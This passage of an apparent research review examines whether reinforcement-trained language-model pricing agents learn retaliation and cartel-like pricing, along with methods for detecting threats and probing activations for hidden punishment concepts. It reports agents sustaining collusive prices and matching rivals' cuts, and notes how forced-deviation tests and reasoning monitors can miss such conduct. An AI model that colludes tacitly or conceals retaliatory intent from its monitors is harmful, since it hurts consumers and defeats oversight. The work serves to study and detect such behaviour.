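A seller trained instead against a scripted rival that copied its last price learned to charge about the monopoly price, because the rival matched any cut a round later. When the seller met its own copy, both charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned 1.5 times the Nash profit. Yet neither responded when the other was forced to cut its price, and the cut gained the deviator 0.39 of a round's Nash profit. The seller had learned to avoid cutting its own price, but it had no practice in answering a rival's cut because the scripted rival never cut first.

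### A rival that cheats until it meets a price war

Tran and Yu programmed another rival to make punishment profitable. It charges the monopoly price of 1.92, but from the third round on it cheats half the time by cutting that price by 10–25%. If the seller starts a price war in the round after a cheat, by pricing at least 0.1 below both the rival's reduced price and the Nash price of 1.47, the rival doesn't cheat for ten rounds.

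Fighting the price war costs the seller 27% of a round's Nash profit. Over a 16-round game, a seller that answers every cheat with a price war still earns 15% more than one that never responds. A seller that matches the cheat, or makes the most profitable one-round reply to it, earns about 9% more than one that never responds, so the price war's advantage over these simpler responses is only about 5%.

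Nine runs of Qwen3-0.6B trained against this rival with a discount factor of 0.9, and a tenth faced a version in which the war cost only 7% of a round's Nash profit. Late in training, the model answered at most 1% of cheats with a war in each of the ten runs. Five runs with larger Qwen3 models and four with Llama-3.2-1B didn't learn the war either. The original rival kept cheating about seven times per game.

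The Qwen3-0.6B sellers learned to copy the rival's last price instead. This is profitable almost at once, because the rival often returns to the monopoly price in the next round, leaving the seller with the lower price.

### Why the war goes unlearned

A price war lowers a seller's profit immediately and raises it only later, by deterring cheating. This delay rules out a war for a seller trained only on its current profit, but it doesn't explain the result for sellers also trained on later profits. Tran and Yu calculated that a war in rounds 3 to 6 would raise total discounted profit by about one round's Nash profit compared with matching. The advantage shrinks as the game goes on and becomes a loss of 0.3 in the last round. The model would therefore have received a large positive update if it had tried an early war.

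In each of the nine runs, the model sampled a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. It can match a price by copying a number from the prompt, but the war price doesn't appear there. The model also can't reach the war price gradually, because a price even slightly above the rival's threshold reduces the seller's profit without stopping the cheating.

Larger models didn't try the price war more often. Before any training, four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters tried it in 2 of 31,543 answers.

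To test this explanation, Tran and Yu inserted prices into training that the model hadn't chosen. The table shows how often Qwen3-0.6B later fought a war of its own accord:

| What was inserted | Runs | Wars as a share of the model's own answers to a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0% |
| A war after one cheat in ten | 4 | 30–58% |
| The same wars, but left out of the learning update | 1 | 0% |
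| The war price in 3% of answers where no cheat had come | 1 | 2% |
| A random price after one cheat in ten | 3 | 0%, 20% and 40% |

The model reliably learned to respond to cheating with a price war when its training included examples of that response and credited them with their results. Experience with a rival that had stopped cheating wasn't enough. Inserting price wars into training had no effect on a seller trained only for current profit, which fits the calculation about delay.

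Results from two other learning methods support the same explanation. Proximal policy optimisation can still learn when all eight games have equal totals, but it also sampled the price war rarely and learned to match. Q-learners, which try every price at random, fought the war in at least a tenth of their answers in 49 of 50 runs. They needed three million rounds, about 30 times as many as the language models had. When the number of rounds was closer to the language models', one Q-learner in 50 fought it.

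For this rival and these small models, the experiments make rare exploration a convincing explanation. A rival that cheated a little less after each mild punishment might be easier to learn from.

### When matching enforces high prices

Copying a rival's price can also deter the rival from undercutting, even though the sellers learned to copy for another reason. Tran and Yu tested this by pairing each trained seller with a duplicate of itself. They counted prices as high if the price-based collusion index was at least 0.5.

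| Training | Runs | Pairs with high prices | Pairs that also match a 10% cut and make it unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the price-copying rival | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Against the cheating rival | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Against the cheating rival, proximal policy optimisation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Against the cheating rival, with wars inserted | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Against the cheating rival, Q-tables | 50 | 14 | 10 |

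The deterred sellers in the first row and most of the matching sellers in the second all charged 2.00 and earned about the same, so only a forced price cut distinguishes them. Regressing one seller's price on the other's last price reveals almost nothing when neither price changes, and it can mislead when prices do change. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer took a positive relationship between these prices as evidence that language-model sellers were punishing each other, but Tran and Yu found the same relationship in a model they had told to maximise only its current profit.

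The deterrence is weak even in the four pairs in the second row. In the simplest case, each seller always copies the other's last price, so a one-round cut from 2.00 to 1.80 bounces back and forth between them. By the demand formula, being the cheaper seller adds 0.088 to the profit of 0.333, and being the dearer one takes away 0.097. The cut is therefore unprofitable only if

0.088 ≤ γ × 0.097, that is, when γ ≥ 0.91.

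Tran and Yu measured gains over nine rounds with a discount factor of 0.95. When prices alternate, nine rounds contain five gains and four losses, so the price cut appears to earn 0.20 of a round's Nash profit. Adding a tenth round would turn this into a loss of 0.07, and continuing forever would make it a loss of 0.18. A tester who sees prices alternate should check whether the cut's profitability depends on the length of the test. In the four enforcing pairs, the lower price usually spread to both sellers and lasted, which made the cut unprofitable within nine rounds.

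Small price cuts were profitable in most pairs, even when the rival matched them. The price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so a cut of up to 5% brings both sellers closer to the price that maximises their joint profit. Cuts of 20% lost money. In two of the nine runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

The matching sellers copied price rises as fully as price cuts, so they weren't responding only to harm. But their matching carried over to a different partner. Tran and Yu paired a seller trained against the cheating rival with one trained against the price-copying rival. When the second seller cut its price, the first matched the cut, and the second lost 0.49 of a round's Nash profit. The first seller gained 0.40 from its own cut, which the second ignored.

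Three of the four sellers that had learned the inserted war fought it only in situations like those in training. One pair normally charged 2.00, and when one seller cut its price by 20% from there, the other only matched the cut, which cost the deviator 0.74 of a round's Nash profit. After both had charged the monopoly price for a while, the same cut set off a war that cost the deviator 3.95 times a round's Nash profit. Another seller fought mainly in early rounds, because the prompt shows the round number and training games had lasted only 16 rounds. A test that forced a cut at a pair's usual price would have missed both wars, so testers need to vary the starting prices, the size of the cut and the round.

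### Threats in words

The trained sellers reply only with prices, but other agents can make explicit threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) built agents that have to recognise one kind of threat.

Suppose Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses, she may run the adverts, which would hurt him. Bob can prepare for this by giving his agent a surrogate goal, which is to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

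The agent has to respond to a threat to burn money (the surrogate threat) exactly as it would to the ordinary threat. One of the methods that Oesterheld and colleagues tested uses a language model three times, with a fresh prompt each time:

1. The first prompt explains surrogate goals and asks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the second prompt asks the model to rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
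3. The third prompt asks for a response to the rewritten scenario, without mentioning surrogate goals.

The separate prompts keep the response from being influenced by the knowledge that the threatened act is harmless.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. The three-step method and fine-tuning each made the agent's responses to the two versions much more alike than a single prompt did. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects in other situations, including scenarios where money might be burned but nobody made a threat. A detector that only looked for mentions of burning money would mistake those scenarios for threats.

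The comparison of responses scores all three steps together, so it doesn't measure how accurately the first prompt detects threats. That prompt also covers only surrogate threats, so the correct answer for Alice's original threat about adverts is "no". A tester looking for coercion in general would have to ask whether the text contains any demand backed by a conditional harm.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss threats that an agent conveys only through its behaviour. A seller that has matched every price cut so far gives its rival a reason not to cut again, even without stating a threat.

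Models can also write about retaliation without carrying it out. When Tran and Yu prompted several untrained models to set prices, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and open models did so in up to 16%. Only GPT-5.2 retaliated when the researchers forced a price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched only 0.37 of the cut. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

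In a separate trading game, Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B agents send each other one message per round. Between 79% and 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no agent responded to a forced deviation. A tester therefore has to check whether agents carry out the threats they state, and also look for unstated threats in their behaviour.

### What reasoning reveals about the opponent

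Some models write out their reasoning before they act. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined this reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The model played 50 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each of five scripted opponents, with 30 rounds per game. The prompt showed at most the last ten rounds and didn't name the opponent's strategy.

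The researchers interrupted the reasoning after every sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of five strategies the opponent was using, and whether to cooperate or defect. They read the probability of each answer from the model's output layer. Random guessing would identify the opponent's strategy 20% of the time.

| Opponent | Identified correctly before reasoning | Identified correctly after reasoning | Probability of the best move after reasoning |
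|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 0% | 26% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 35% |

Reasoning helped the model most with the opponent that always cooperates and hardly helped it recognise the two that retaliate. Recognising them is difficult partly because several strategies can fit the same ten rounds. After a run of mutual defections, for example, tit-for-tat looks like unconditional defection. The model then tended to defect, although cooperating would have led tit-for-tat to cooperate again.

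In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had given the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it, so lack of information wasn't the only cause. The model could also choose a good move without identifying its opponent correctly. Defecting is best against a random opponent, and the model usually did so without recognising the opponent.

To see whether the written reasoning mattered, Tirapongprasert and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for later sentences changed. They compared each change with the average for sentences equally far apart, because nearby sentences affect each other most. Deleting some sentences about the opponent's past moves greatly changed the predictions for later sentences about its strategy. The model's answer about the opponent also tended to change before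 its answer about what to do. This suggests that how the model identifies the opponent influences its move, although the order alone isn't proof.

### Words about punishment in the activations

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for concepts that the model didn't write down. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a middle layer's activations are pushing the model towards. They divided each round's reasoning into 40 parts and checked whether words such as "punish", "retaliate" or "vengeance" appeared among the top 20 candidates.

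In 71% of rounds, words from this group appeared in the activations but never in the written reasoning. They showed up in the following share of the 40 parts, on average:

| Opponent | Share of the reasoning with punishment words in the activations |
|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 74.2% |
| Tit-for-tat | 70.4% |
| Grim trigger | 68.4% |
| Always cooperates | 59.4% |
| Always defects | 55.8% |

The differences between opponents are statistically reliable, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues link them to how much each opponent reacts to the model. But the random opponent, which doesn't react at all, has the highest figure. They suggest that its unpredictability makes the model consider punishment. The model may therefore use the words because it is trying to explain the opponent's defections, whether or not those defections are retaliation.

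The word list also doesn't show who would be punishing whom. "Retaliate" could appear because the model is considering retaliation, expects it from the opponent, or is interpreting an earlier move. In the case the researchers describe in most detail, the model was concerned that the opponent was punishing and exploiting it. Counting these words would therefore be a poor way to detect the model's own intention to retaliate.

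### Probes trained on the opponent's strategy

A more direct method is to train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a chosen fact from the activations. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They had the models play repeated games with two actions and random payoffs, and recorded the activations just before each model chose its move. They then trained linear probes on part of the data and tested them on unseen games.

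In one experiment the opponent was one of two types, and the probe had to say which. Guessing would be right half the time.

| How the two types differed | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| How often they chose each action | above 75% for the larger models |
| How often they chose each action in "red" and "blue" rounds | below 65% |
| Their payoffs, from which their behaviour had to be worked out | below 65%, sometimes close to guessing |

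Other probes estimated how often the opponent chose each action. They did better than guessing randomly, always predicting the average, or asking the model directly.

The most useful control was a linear predictor trained on the raw information in the prompt. It estimated how often the opponent chose each action almost as well as the probe did, so that probe may have recovered little more than a count of past moves. The control performed close to chance at predicting the opponent's type. The probe did better, which suggests that the model had combined the information in a way not already present in the raw data.

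### Why a belief is not an intention

Sobotka and colleagues use "internal belief" to mean an accurate estimate that a probe can recover from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. The distinction matters because the best move given the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Part of the gap came from the model's preference for whichever action was labeled "A".

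Sellers with the same belief about a rival can have different plans. After detecting a price cut, a seller might retaliate, ignore it, or lower its own price only because that is now more profitable. In Tran and Yu's experiment, the prompts of both the deterred and the matching sellers include the last price. A probe might therefore detect a rival's cut equally well in both, although only the matching sellers respond to it.

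The opponents in Sobotka and colleagues' study also chose their moves with fixed probabilities, whatever the model did, so they couldn't retaliate and the model had nothing to gain by punishing them. Even a probe that recognised these opponents perfectly would not show how the model would treat a partner whose behaviour it could change.

Changing the activations directly can show whether the decoded information affects the model's move. Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations to simulate an opponent following a different strategy. In about 70% of trials, this brought the model's choices closer to those it made when the opponent really followed that strategy, compared with 50% expected by chance. The representation therefore influences the move, but not reliably. Tirapongprasert and colleagues deleted sentences but did not alter activations, so their evidence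 about punishment words is only correlational.

The same intervention could test for retaliation. A tester would find the direction that represents a rival's price cut, add it when the rival has kept its price, and remove it after a real cut. If adding it makes the seller lower its price and removing it stops the seller from doing so, that representation helps cause the response. Random directions of the same size and the direction for a price rise would serve as controls.

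Neither study trained a probe to predict, before a rival deviates, whether the agent would retaliate. Forced-deviation tests could supply the labels. For each saved situation, the tester would cut the rival's price in a copy of the market and record the agent's response. The probe would then have to predict that response from activations recorded before the cut.

The sellers that fight price wars only in certain situations would be good test subjects, because the same policy would provide examples of both retaliation and restraint. If a seller fights only after both sellers have charged the monopoly price, a probe could score perfectly just by decoding the current price. The probe would therefore need to outperform the raw-information control, a predictor that uses only the prices and the round number, and keep doing so on sellers from other training runs.
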